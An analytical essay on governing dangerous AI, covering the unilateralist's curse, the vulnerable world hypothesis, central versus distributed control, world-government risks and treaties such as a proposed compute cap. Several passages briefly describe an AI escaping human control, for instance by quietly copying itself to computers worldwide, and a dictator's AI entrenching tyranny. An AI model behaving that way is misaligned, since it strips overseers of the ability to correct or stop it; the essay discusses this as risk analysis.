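In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, an action has a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action is good. The chance that somebody acts is about 50 per cent with four people and 97 per cent with twenty. One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

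Giving the decision to one person would end the curse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it could be anyone, even the tallest person in the group, though this would not protect the group from that person's own mistakes. A majority vote does much better. With the same numbers and five people, the results are:

| Who decides | Chance of taking the harmful action |
|---|---|
| Anyone who wants to act | 58% |
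| One person on behalf of all | 16% |
| A majority of the five | 3% |

A dictator would therefore be much better than a free-for-all, but a vote would be better still. The vote works this well only if the five make independent errors and the losers accept the result. Requiring everyone to agree would go too far, because if the action were good, with a value of +1, there would be a 58 per cent chance that at least one of the five would block it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this rule with the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution.

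Developers could also correct for the curse themselves. In one version of the model, when four people could act, each should go ahead only if their estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates, rather than just above zero. This would take unusual self-restraint from a company that believed its product would benefit the world.

National laws can solve the problem within one country, but it remains between countries, because the government most optimistic about a technology is the most likely to allow it. There is one encouraging precedent for solving it without a central authority. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where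 they broadly agreed on guidelines. But they were scientists delaying their own research for some months, while an AI company that paused could lose billions of dollars to a competitor that did not.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their view, since people who acted against the wishes of their contemporaries brought about much of what we now consider progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. An online forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may simply remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse brought them closer to the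 right amount of it.

The historical record is a good reason not to apply the rule to everything. But it consists mostly of actions whose harm people could survive and learn from, so it is little help in judging an AI release that nobody could reverse. The record is also a reason to support whistleblowers, whom a central authority without independent critics would probably silence first.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

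Bostrom makes a broader case for central power by comparing inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey rather than black only because they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to build one, governments might have had to confiscate glass and search people's homes to save any cities.

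According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and states have no reliable way to settle their most serious conflicts. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

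He distinguishes four ways in which this could happen:

- **Easy destruction.** Individuals or small groups become able to kill millions, as in the example of the home-made nuclear bomb.
- **Dangerous incentives for the powerful.** A few states or companies can cause devastation and have strong reasons to take the risk, for instance because whoever strikes first wins.
- **Many small harms.** Millions of people each do a little damage, as with a much worse version of global warming.
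- **Unforeseen accidents.** A technology carries a hidden danger, and sensible people go ahead because they expect it to do more good than harm.

Bostrom argues that the world lacks two things it would need to be safe from the whole range of threats. The first is policing good enough to stop almost anyone from preparing a catastrophe. In an extreme version, everybody would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI would monitor for suspicious behaviour. The second is global governance strong enough to force every state to cooperate when the stakes are highest. A country that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, could endanger everyone else.

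AI could be dangerous in several of these ways. Bostrom counts a race to build superintelligence as a case of dangerous incentives, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. A central authority could remove that choice. If AI made biological weapons easy to design, the danger would be easy destruction. Policing would then matter more, though it might not require a freedom tag. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. Governments could restrict access to the most dangerous AI systems in a similar way.

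Central control helps much less with unforeseen accidents, which Bostrom defines as cases in which even perfectly cooperating decision-makers would go ahead because they had misjudged the danger. If people lose control of AI because of a flaw that nobody has noticed, a world authority could make the same mistake as a private company. Bostrom's argument for central control of AI is therefore stronger if developers know they are taking a terrible risk, since ending the race would probably make them stop. Developers who don't recognize the risk need better critics.

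The hypothesis has critics. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on an effective altruism forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we need not assume technological development will continue. Bostrom has a good answer to the point about motives if a weapon makes mass destruction easy. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million (over 8,000 people worldwide) would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. The objection is stronger for the most capable AI, because only a few companies can build it and none of them wants a catastrophe. But a company racing its competitors can still cause one unintentionally.

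Bostrom also acknowledges that surveillance could protect tyrants from rebellion, and that a world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even an unused surveillance system would be dangerous, because it would give a future tyrant what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system. But he also says that, under his hypothesis, one dominant superpower would be enough if it could impose safety measures on everyone else in an emergency. His argument supports strong central power but doesn't settle whether that power should be democratic, and he doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

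Bostrom thinks that countries might need years to negotiate and build a control system, but might have only days once a black ball appears. The superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament, although both understood the danger. The risk of acting too late is a strong reason to prepare early, for instance by agreeing on inspections of large data centres. It is a weaker reason to give anyone sweeping powers in advance, because whoever holds them could misuse them long before any black ball appears.

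### Ten developers or one authority

A rough calculation shows how much incompetence a central authority could get away with. Suppose ten independent developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.98^10 = 18.3 per cent

A single authority that replaced all ten developers would be safer as long as its own risk of causing a catastrophe stayed below 18.3 per cent. This holds even if it were nine times as likely to cause one as any single developer.

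This assumes that nobody can contain a failure. If one developer's system began to misbehave, the others might disconnect it from their networks, lend engineers, or use their own AI to defend against it. The more failures they can contain, the weaker the case for a single authority becomes:

| Share of failures that others contain | Chance of a catastrophe with ten developers |
|---|---|
| None | 18.3% |
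| 50% | 9.6% |
| 80% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 2.0% |

If others contain 80 per cent of failures, the authority is safer than the ten developers only if it keeps its own risk below 3.9 per cent, about twice the risk from one developer. At 90 per cent, ten developers are about as safe as one developer working alone with nobody to contain its failures. Neighbours could probably contain an AI that blacked out one country's grid. They could not contain one that had quietly copied itself to computers all over the world, so the risk from such failures would stay at 18.3 per cent.

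The model leaves out several things that could change the result. For example, failures may be correlated, because developers use similar chips, data and training methods. If all ten systems shared one flaw and always failed together, the chance of a catastrophe would be only 2 per cent. But the catastrophe might be much larger, because nobody would have a sound system to contain it.

The 2 per cent risk is also unlikely to stay fixed. If racing raised each developer's risk to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 40 per cent, which would strengthen the case for central control. But the calculation assumes that a central authority would run only one project. If it ran ten, each with a 2 per cent risk, the chance would again be 18.3 per cent. Central control would make the world safer only if the authority ran fewer projects or ran them more carefully.

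Finally, the model covers only accidents. It leaves out the possibility that the authority would use a perfectly obedient AI to oppress people, which is what most opponents of central control fear.

### Who can refuse?

How careful an authority is depends partly on how many people can stop a project. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways organisations combine the judgements of people who make mistakes: a "hierarchy", where a project goes ahead only if one manager and then a second approve it, and a "polyarchy", where either manager can approve it alone.

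Suppose each reviewer approves 20 per cent of unsafe AI projects and 80 per cent of safe ones, and the reviewers' errors are independent.

| Rule | Unsafe projects approved | Safe projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 4% | 64% |
| Either is enough | 36% | 96% |
| The second obeys the first | 20% | 80% |

Requiring both reviewers to agree makes unsafe approvals nine times rarer than letting either approve a project alone. But if the second reviewer always repeats the first one's decision, requiring his approval adds no protection. If he obeys the first reviewer half the time and judges independently otherwise, 12 per cent of unsafe projects get through.

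The word "hierarchy" is misleading here because it suggests people taking orders. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, the second manager judges the project for himself and is free to reject it. A dictatorship may collect signatures from ten ministries and still have only one real reviewer if the ministers know which projects the ruler likes. Independent veto points, meaning people whose refusal is enough to stop a decision, make a government more cautious, but centralisation alone does not give a dictatorship any.

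Extra caution also blocks safe projects. Suppose that ten out of 100 proposed projects are unsafe. Requiring approval from both reviewers, rather than from either one, would stop about three more unsafe projects and about 29 more safe ones. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if an unsafe project does at least nine times as much harm as a safe one does good. The harm from a system that might escape human control would far exceed that threshold, but the harm from a program that schedules hospital appointments probably would not reach it. Sah (1991) notes that almost all the major office equipment companies failed to see an attractive market for photocopying, and Xerox was the exception. If every company had needed the others' approval, office workers might have waited much longer for a photocopier.

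Today's AI industry is closer to a polyarchy. If one company rejects a dangerous project, another can take it up, and an engineer who thinks his employer is too cautious can start his own company. A democracy could add the double check without giving up elections or a free press. It could require a licence for the most dangerous projects, with separate approval from a technical agency and a safety board that the government can't easily dismiss.

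But a licence binds only developers in the country that requires it. If the same unsafe project comes up in ten countries, it needs approval in only one of them. With the same reviewers as before, the chance that it goes ahead somewhere is:

| | One world authority | Ten separate countries |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers judge independently | 4% | 34% |
| The second obeys the first | 20% | 89% |

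Ten careful democracies carry a 34 per cent risk, compared with 20 per cent for a single world dictatorship full of yes-men. This is about the strongest case for a dictatorship, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it. But in the same table, the risk under an accountable world authority is a fifth of the dictatorship's, so the table gives no reason to prefer the dictatorship if both are possible.

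The 34 per cent figure is probably too high, because it leaves out what countries could learn from one another. If one country published its reasons for rejecting a project, reviewers elsewhere would be more likely to notice the same flaw. Countries could also agree to act only together, though a rule that all ten must approve would let only about 1 per cent of safe projects through. A less strict rule, such as a majority vote on the few most dangerous projects, would avoid most of the danger while blocking fewer safe projects.

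### Do autocracies act faster and plan longer?

Some people think authoritarian states have another advantage because their leaders can ban a technology without waiting for a vote or a lawsuit, and can plan for decades without facing elections. A 2025 opinion piece, Oman Observer's *Can democracy survive AI?*, predicts that AI may make closed political systems more stable than open ones, and that transparency and checks and balances could become liabilities when change is rapid. This is a forecast rather than evidence, and it is about which regimes will last, which doesn't show how carefully they would control AI.

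Bitcoin mining, like AI training, uses specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so China's ban on it is a useful precedent. In the spring of 2021, China had nearly half of the world's mining. After the government cracked down, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated China's share at zero in July. Few democracies could have shut down so large an industry in a few months. But by September the estimate was back above a fifth, apparently because many miners had carried on in secret. If even a small AI project could be catastrophic, a ban that left much of the industry operating in secret would not be enough.

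Biological weapons are a worse precedent for authoritarian control. In November 1969, President Nixon renounced them, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, which included the laboratory that leaked anthrax at Sverdlovsk. Soviet leaders had the power to end the programme but chose not to, and no journalist or legislator could expose them. Without that kind of scrutiny, an authoritarian state's promise to halt AI development would also be hard for other countries to believe, and if they didn't believe it, they would probably keep racing.

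Democracies can also act quickly when the executive has the authority. Germany ordered its seven oldest nuclear reactors offline within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and closed its last reactors in 2023. But speed is valuable only if the government stops the right thing, and many energy experts think the closures were a mistake because nuclear power causes far fewer deaths than coal.

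A government also has to learn of a danger in time to stop it. In January 2020, China locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, within hours of announcing the decision. Almost three weeks earlier, the city's police had reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues about the new disease. The government acted quickly once its leaders decided to, but its police had helped delay that decision. An autocrat's speed would be most useful if the warning came from a source he could not suppress, such as a foreign government or an unmistakable disaster.

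Central control can slow decisions down. Sah argues that coordination nearly always causes delay, because each decision has to wait for others, and that these delays probably matter more when conditions change quickly. A single world agency that had to examine every new AI system might have a long queue. It would be tempted to approve systems without examining them properly, or to skip the small projects and hope that none was dangerous.

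Democracies have a weakness in long-term planning. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. The same problem is severe for advanced AI, because a politician who prevented a catastrophe would have no visible result to show voters. A dictator could pay for prevention without worrying about the next election.

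A ruler who expects to govern for thirty years has a reason to invest in his country, but one who fears a coup next month may care more about keeping his generals happy. Long-lasting plans can also be bad ones. China introduced its one-child policy in 1980 and kept it until 2015, although by the early 1990s births had fallen below the level needed to maintain the population. An elected government might have abandoned the policy sooner, even if only to win votes.

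Supporters of authoritarian planning often cite the rapid growth of Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew and South Korea under Park Chung Hee. Sah replies that these cases are unrepresentative. In the four decades before he wrote, the great majority of developing countries had highly centralised governments, and nearly all of these performed poorly.

A careful dictator's restraint on AI might not outlast him unless he also finds a good successor. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found in a theoretical model that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people choose their replacements. If one leader appoints everyone, a capable leader can fill the organisation with capable people, or a bad one with incapable people.

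## Why a world government is a different case from a national dictatorship

If a national dictatorship handles AI badly, other countries can defeat it in a war, shelter people who flee from it, show its citizens that life could be better, and detect accidents that its officials try to hide, as Sweden did after Chernobyl. A world government would have nobody outside it to do any of this. If it were totalitarian, it would be much harder to remove than any past dictatorship, and even a democratic one would lose some ways of discovering its mistakes.

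### What other countries provide

Democracies also benefit when other governments make different decisions. In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that doctors later gave to pregnant women for nausea. Dozens of countries allowed it. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept asking for more evidence of its safety until late 1961, when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in America. A single world regulator would have made one decision for everybody, and most regulators at the time allowed the drug.

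Something similar could happen with an AI system that gave bad medical advice, since patients in countries that had refused it would do better. It couldn't happen with an AI that escaped human control, because the harm would also reach the countries that had refused it.

Neighbouring countries also give people somewhere to go. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to keep the rest in. In September 1989 Hungary began letting East Germans cross its border into Austria. Tens of thousands left within weeks, protests grew at home, and the Wall opened in November.

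The influence of foreign examples is less certain. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, compared East Germans who could watch West German television with people around Dresden, where reception was very poor. The viewers were more satisfied with the communist regime, perhaps because the entertainment made life there easier to bear. Seeing a freer country on television evidently doesn't turn everyone against a dictatorship, though it may still affect the officials who run it.

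### How totalitarian regimes have ended

80,000 Hours attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to external competition, internal resistance and the problem of succession. War is the clearest form of external competition. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany and imperial Japan, and Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979. A totalitarian state with much better AI than its rivals might conquer them or frighten them into obeying, while one whose AI lagged behind might become easier to defeat. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it wouldn't need a lead in AI to be safe from foreign defeat.

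AI could weaken internal resistance through surveillance, better lie detection and weapons that need no soldiers, though 80,000 Hours notes that new technology could also help opponents share information. The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that surveillance would matter much. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he argues that totalitarian regimes were already secure against their own people. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, though millions starved under them, and their successors began reforms when conditions were better. After Stalin, the Soviet government could keep the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

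Caplan therefore argues that totalitarian regimes weakened mainly through succession. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping turned China towards markets within a few years of Mao's death, and Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms ended in the collapse of the Soviet Union. In each case, the new leader was unwilling to keep doing what totalitarian rule required. This account probably understates the role of resistance. Polish strikers and East German crowds succeeded partly because Gorbachev would not send tanks against them, but he faced that decision only because they had protested.

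Caplan thinks these leaders changed course largely because freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the people most likely to see those countries. A regime could keep its future leaders loyal by cutting off contact with the outside world, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it would then stop learning from other countries and fall behind them, perhaps so far that those countries could remove the regime at little risk. Caplan called this the "totalitarian dilemma" on Econlib (2005), the blog where he previewed the chapter. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to admire, and with no rivals, it could let science and the economy stagnate.

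Roughly the same would be true if a few totalitarian states divided the world among themselves, as in George Orwell's *1984*. Each would only have to keep pace with other stagnant societies, and none would make the others look bad. So having several governments would not remove the danger if none of them were free.

Caplan expected technologies that have little to do with AI to help with succession. A regime might use brain scans or genetic tests to keep sceptics out of the party, or drugs to keep its leader alive for centuries. 80,000 Hours suggests a more direct solution, in which a dictator puts an AI in charge of the army and the police and orders it to pursue his aims after his death. The AI could keep many copies of itself, check them against one another for errors, and move to new machines as the old ones wore out.

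This would work only if the dictator's engineers could make an AI follow his wishes for centuries, even in situations he never imagined. AI safety researchers worry about the same unsolved problem. Solving it would let the regime make its tyranny permanent, but the regime might lose control of the AI if its engineers failed.

Stagnation would also leave a world state vulnerable to dangers other than rivals, such as new diseases. Caplan observes that totalitarian regimes are bad at foreseeing disasters, because warning of one looks disloyal, but sometimes good at mobilising against a danger they take seriously. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, yet he built an atom bomb very quickly. If a world state failed to foresee a disaster, there would be no other government to warn of it, and a great many people could die.

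### Two guesses at the probability

Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years, and last for a thousand years or more, at 5 per cent. He also gave estimates for several conditions:

| If, over the next thousand years... | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| the number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| the number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
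| genetic screening for personality is cheap and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| genetic screening for personality is cheap and governments regulate it heavily | 10% |

On these numbers, a single government makes the disaster 250 times as likely as a world with at least as many countries as in 2008. But the numbers are hard to reconcile with Caplan's statement that a world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than 50 per cent, his 25 per cent figure implies an overall risk of at least 12.5 per cent, well above 5 per cent. For the overall risk to be 5 per cent, the chance of a single government could be at most 20 per cent.

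The estimate by 80,000 Hours is far lower than Caplan's, mainly because it covers about a century rather than a thousand years. Its three guesses about whether permanent entrenchment will be possible, attempted and successful (25, 25 and 5 per cent) multiply to about 0.3 per cent. Caplan's risk, if spread evenly over his thousand years, would be fairly close to that, at about 0.5 per cent per century. The two estimates also describe different events, because 80,000 Hours includes the permanent loss of one large country, which Caplan leaves out.

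Both figures are guesses. Caplan acknowledges that there are very few cases to learn from, and that the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so closely linked that they nearly count as one case. The 80,000 Hours figure is the product of three guesses, so small changes to them can change the result a great deal. Doubling all three would raise the estimate to 2.5 per cent, and halving all three would lower it to 0.04 per cent.

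People also change their minds about how serious the danger is. The profile with the 0.3 per cent estimate treats stable totalitarianism as somewhat less pressing than the organisation's main priorities. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) looks at the wider danger that AI will concentrate power, which 80,000 Hours now considers among the world's most pressing issues. The most useful part of Caplan's estimate is the comparison between one government and many, which could be roughly right even if every number is wrong.

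### Objections to a democratic world government

Ilya Somin, an American law professor, supports free trade and largely open borders but opposes even a democratic world government. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues that people make better decisions when they choose where to live than when they vote. One vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues. Someone thinking of emigrating has a strong reason to research the decision because they will live with the result. Under a world government, people could no longer leave, and voters would have to judge policies for places they know almost nothing about.

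He concedes that a world government might let people move more freely between its provinces, which could have different local laws. But they couldn't escape the laws it applied to everyone, which would probably include rules on the most dangerous AI.

Somin also values competition between governments because it pushes them to treat businesses and workers well enough to keep them. He criticises a planned 15 per cent minimum tax on multinational companies, which about 140 governments endorsed, because it would stop countries from undercutting one another. Competition is a good check on excessive taxation, but it can hinder governments that are trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. A developer could escape a strict safety law by moving to a country without one, and governments that wanted to keep their developers would hesitate to pass such laws.

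His most serious objection is that a democratic world government might not stay democratic. He supposes that it has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and says that this adds up to 37 per cent over a century. The correct figure is 63 per cent, which makes his argument stronger; 37 per cent is the chance that it would remain a democracy. He adds that the yearly risk might well be higher than 1 per cent, since most of the world's people have little or no experience of stable democracy.

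National democracies also fail, but many of them recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year a democracy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 3 per cent chance of becoming a democracy again. Over the long run, a country will spend 25 per cent of its time under dictatorship. If the world has ten such countries and they change independently, the chance that all ten are dictatorships at once is about one in a million. If the world has one government with the same yearly chances, everybody will live under a dictatorship 25 per cent of the time.

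The average person is no worse off under a world government if it is as likely to be a dictatorship as a national government is. But a dictatorship without free neighbours would probably find it easier to stay in power. If its chance of ending fell from 3 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent, the world would spend 91 per cent of its time under dictatorship. However, having many countries would be less of an advantage in practice, because their fates are not independent. Several European democracies collapsed in the 1920s and 1930s, for example, and their dictators encouraged one another.

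A world government might prevent nuclear war by controlling all nuclear weapons, but Somin warns that it could then bomb a rebellious city without fear of retaliation. It could misuse a monopoly on the most capable AI with as little fear, and AI would be more useful than a bomb for finding individual rebels. Somin guesses that the chance of a world government becoming totalitarian within a century or two is far below 50 per cent, but he opposes creating one because he considers even a small chance too dangerous when other solutions might work.

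### A world government that nobody voted for

Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically. Bostrom had suggested in his essay on singletons that one country might use a breakthrough in a technology such as AI to subdue the rest and form a world government. Caplan thought modern communications made it very unlikely that the country could keep the breakthrough to itself for long enough to do this.

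Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, takes Bostrom's possibility seriously. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. The note argues that the first project to build it could become a world government in practice without anyone having planned one. The argument has four premises:

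1. The project learns how to make its AI reliably follow a set of instructions.
2. The project's governing board has the final say over those instructions, including later changes to them.
3. The AI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence while everyone else is far behind.
4. With superintelligence, the project can overpower every other state before anybody stops it.

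The board would then decide what happened to the world. It might have automated more than 99 per cent of the economy, built its own army and disarmed all the others. It could still give power back, for instance by sharing its AI with other governments, but nobody could force it to.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 41 per cent chance, and at 50 per cent each it would have a 6 per cent chance. Forethought presents the idea as one possibility among several, and accepts that nobody knows how fast, long or concentrated such a burst of progress would be.

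History gives some support to Caplan's doubts about premise 4. The United States was the only country with atom bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Barnett's essay on AI pauses recounts that from 1945 to 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the United States should threaten Moscow with a nuclear strike unless the Soviets accepted a world government. The United States never did. But it had few bombs at first, and it couldn't use them to invent better bombs or run an occupied country. A lead in superintelligence might be much more useful to a would-be conqueror.

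Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own national government has more force at its disposal and could take it over. A national project would be harder to stop, though other countries might threaten war, or withhold the equipment needed to make chips, until it shared its AI. If the project did become a world government, its constitution would matter enormously. Forethought therefore favours several safeguards:

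- **A coalition of democracies.** If one member became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it.
- **Interim terms.** The founding agreement would expire after some years, and members would have to negotiate a new one.
- **Fixed, weighted votes.** Larger countries would get more votes, but no country could gain votes by increasing its population.
- **Promises to outsiders.** Countries outside the coalition would share the benefits and receive credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty.

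The reason for the rule on population is that digital citizens might be possible by then, and a government could copy them by the million to gain votes. Giving every country one vote would be unfair in another way, since around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. But Forethought admits that fixed weights would become unfair as real populations changed. Fixed weights would also let a member keep its votes after it stopped being a democracy, unless the other members could suspend its voting rights. The European Union has a procedure for this, but it needs the agreement of every other member, and for years Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other from it.

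A more basic problem is that the coalition would control more of the world's armies and chip factories than any one country does, and would face fewer possible opponents. Forethought acknowledges that this would make it harder for outsiders to keep a balance of power. So although a coalition makes a world government less likely to be a dictatorship, it also raises the chance that a world government forms at all.

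The precedent for interim terms is Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. Its members signed temporary agreements in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes and accepted a limit of 40 per cent under the new rules. *How to make the future better* recommends that any major new institution of this kind should need periodic reauthorisation. This is sensible, but Intelsat's satellites gave nobody the power to ignore the agreement. If a few members controlled a superintelligence when the interim terms ran out, the others would need some way to make them negotiate. The agreement would have to give each member that power from the start, for example by ensuring that the AI could run only with keys held in several countries.

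### Who would be left out

The coalition would represent hundreds of millions of the world's roughly 8 billion people, so it would exclude most of humanity from decisions that could affect everyone for centuries. Forethought gives several reasons for accepting this. The United States would probably refuse to join a project that the whole world controlled, and might go ahead alone. Voters in the likely member countries also seem more committed to democracy. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be good, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to take part.

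The two cases also differ in how many moral views would have influence. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies that number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. Forethought concludes that avoiding autocracy matters much more than including everybody.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the arithmetic is a poor way to reach it. By the same measure, replacing one dictator with a committee of ten would count as much as extending representation from 800 million people to 8 billion. The measure would make more sense if people's views were randomly distributed, because a few hundred million people would then hold almost every view. But religion, history and interests differ from country to country. A coalition of rich democracies could leave out most Africans and most Muslims, and adding more Americans would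 not make up for that.

Forethought warns that excluded governments could also steal the AI, cut corners on safety in their own projects or attack the coalition's data centres, so it wants the coalition to reassure them. But reassurance from a much stronger power is hard to believe. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia invaded Ukraine twenty years later. China would have good reason to remember this if an American-led coalition asked it to stop building its own AI in return for a promise.

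Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively judges an international project to be the best feasible option, but raises concerns about bureaucracy and bad decisions as well as concentrated power. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes opening AI companies widely to foreign investors, under rules set by a government. Foreigners would then share in the profits without the need for a world authority. But the poorest countries could afford few shares and so would have little influence, and the government that made the rules could still seize the company.

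### Restraint without a world state

All these plans assume that somebody will build the most dangerous AI. Governments might instead agree to stop everyone from building it. The closest precedent for a strong agreement of this kind is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous stage of nuclear production, from uranium mines to the plants that could make material for bombs. An earlier American report, on which the plan drew, proposed spreading these plants across many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would notice and would still have their own.

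Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan, added that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and refused to accept an authority where America's allies could outvote the Soviets. The plan stalled after a December 1946 vote in which the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

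This authority would not have been a world government, because it could not have set taxes, written criminal laws or appointed a country's prime minister. But it would have needed enough power to overrule the Soviet Union on the most important military question of the time, and the Soviet Union would not grant it that power. An AI agreement would face the same problem of timing. A country that is behind will not want inspectors while the leading country keeps its best systems, and the leading country will not want to give up those systems before inspections have begun.

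In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney describes an alternative to both anarchy, in which states are unrestrained, and a world state that nobody could restrain. Under this arrangement, which he calls "negarchy", states bind one another so that none can dominate. His main historical example is the United States before the Civil War. The states gave up the right to fight one another but kept their own militias, and the central government had only a small army.

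If this arrangement were applied to AI, each country would keep its own data centres, but other members could inspect them and block the most dangerous projects. Nobody would gain a central army or a single AI that governed everyone. The members would be independent reviewers, but each could also block safe projects. An arrangement that leaves its members armed can also break down violently, as Deudney's example did in a war that killed more than 600,000 people.

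Weaker agreements have also restrained states. Joseph Cirincione writes in Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection that 23 countries had nuclear weapons or were trying to develop them in the 1960s, compared with nine that had them by 2008. By then, nearly every country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Somin cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement that sharply reduced the pollution destroying the ozone layer. He argues that a handful of major powers can cooperate without a world government because each knows the agreement will collapse if it cheats.

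AI is in some ways a good candidate for control by treaty, since two countries build nearly all of the most capable systems. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let its most powerful members keep their nuclear weapons, and it failed to stop North Korea from building its own. Similar gaps in an AI treaty could be more dangerous, because the world has survived nine nuclear powers but might not survive even one country building an uncontrollable AI.

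*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a much stricter treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitored smaller ones. Anyone who owned AI chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s, a leading chip of 2023, would have to keep them where inspectors could check them. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient ways to train dangerous AI.

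The limit of 16 chips is small but consistent with the limit on training. At 40 per cent of its top speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A secret project would therefore need many more chips, which few companies can make. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty and that advances in AI could make it less effective. The United States and China have so far agreed only to a dialogue.

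### Would a lasting pause need a world state?

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, argues that a treaty of this kind could not last because any country that broke it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He points out that governments can't even get rid of tax havens, where the temptation is much smaller. As AI became cheaper to train, he argues, the authorities would have to watch ever smaller groups of people and suppress the publication of ordinary research. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he is uncertain.

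Barnett cites an estimate, from research on image recognition, that the computing needed to train a system to a given level of performance halves about every nine months. At that rate it would fall roughly 10,000-fold in ten years, so a system that would take 16 chips five years to train today would take the same chips about four hours. Governments would have to lower the treaty's limits repeatedly, until they were inspecting small businesses and then homes.

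But a treaty would also slow the progress that makes training cheaper. Scher and colleagues want to ban research that contributes to this progress. Chip prices have fallen because companies could sell billions of better chips, and a treaty would ban much of that business. Barnett argues that even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress might cancel this out in a decade, but the chip industry would have to keep improving at its usual speed despite the lost sales.

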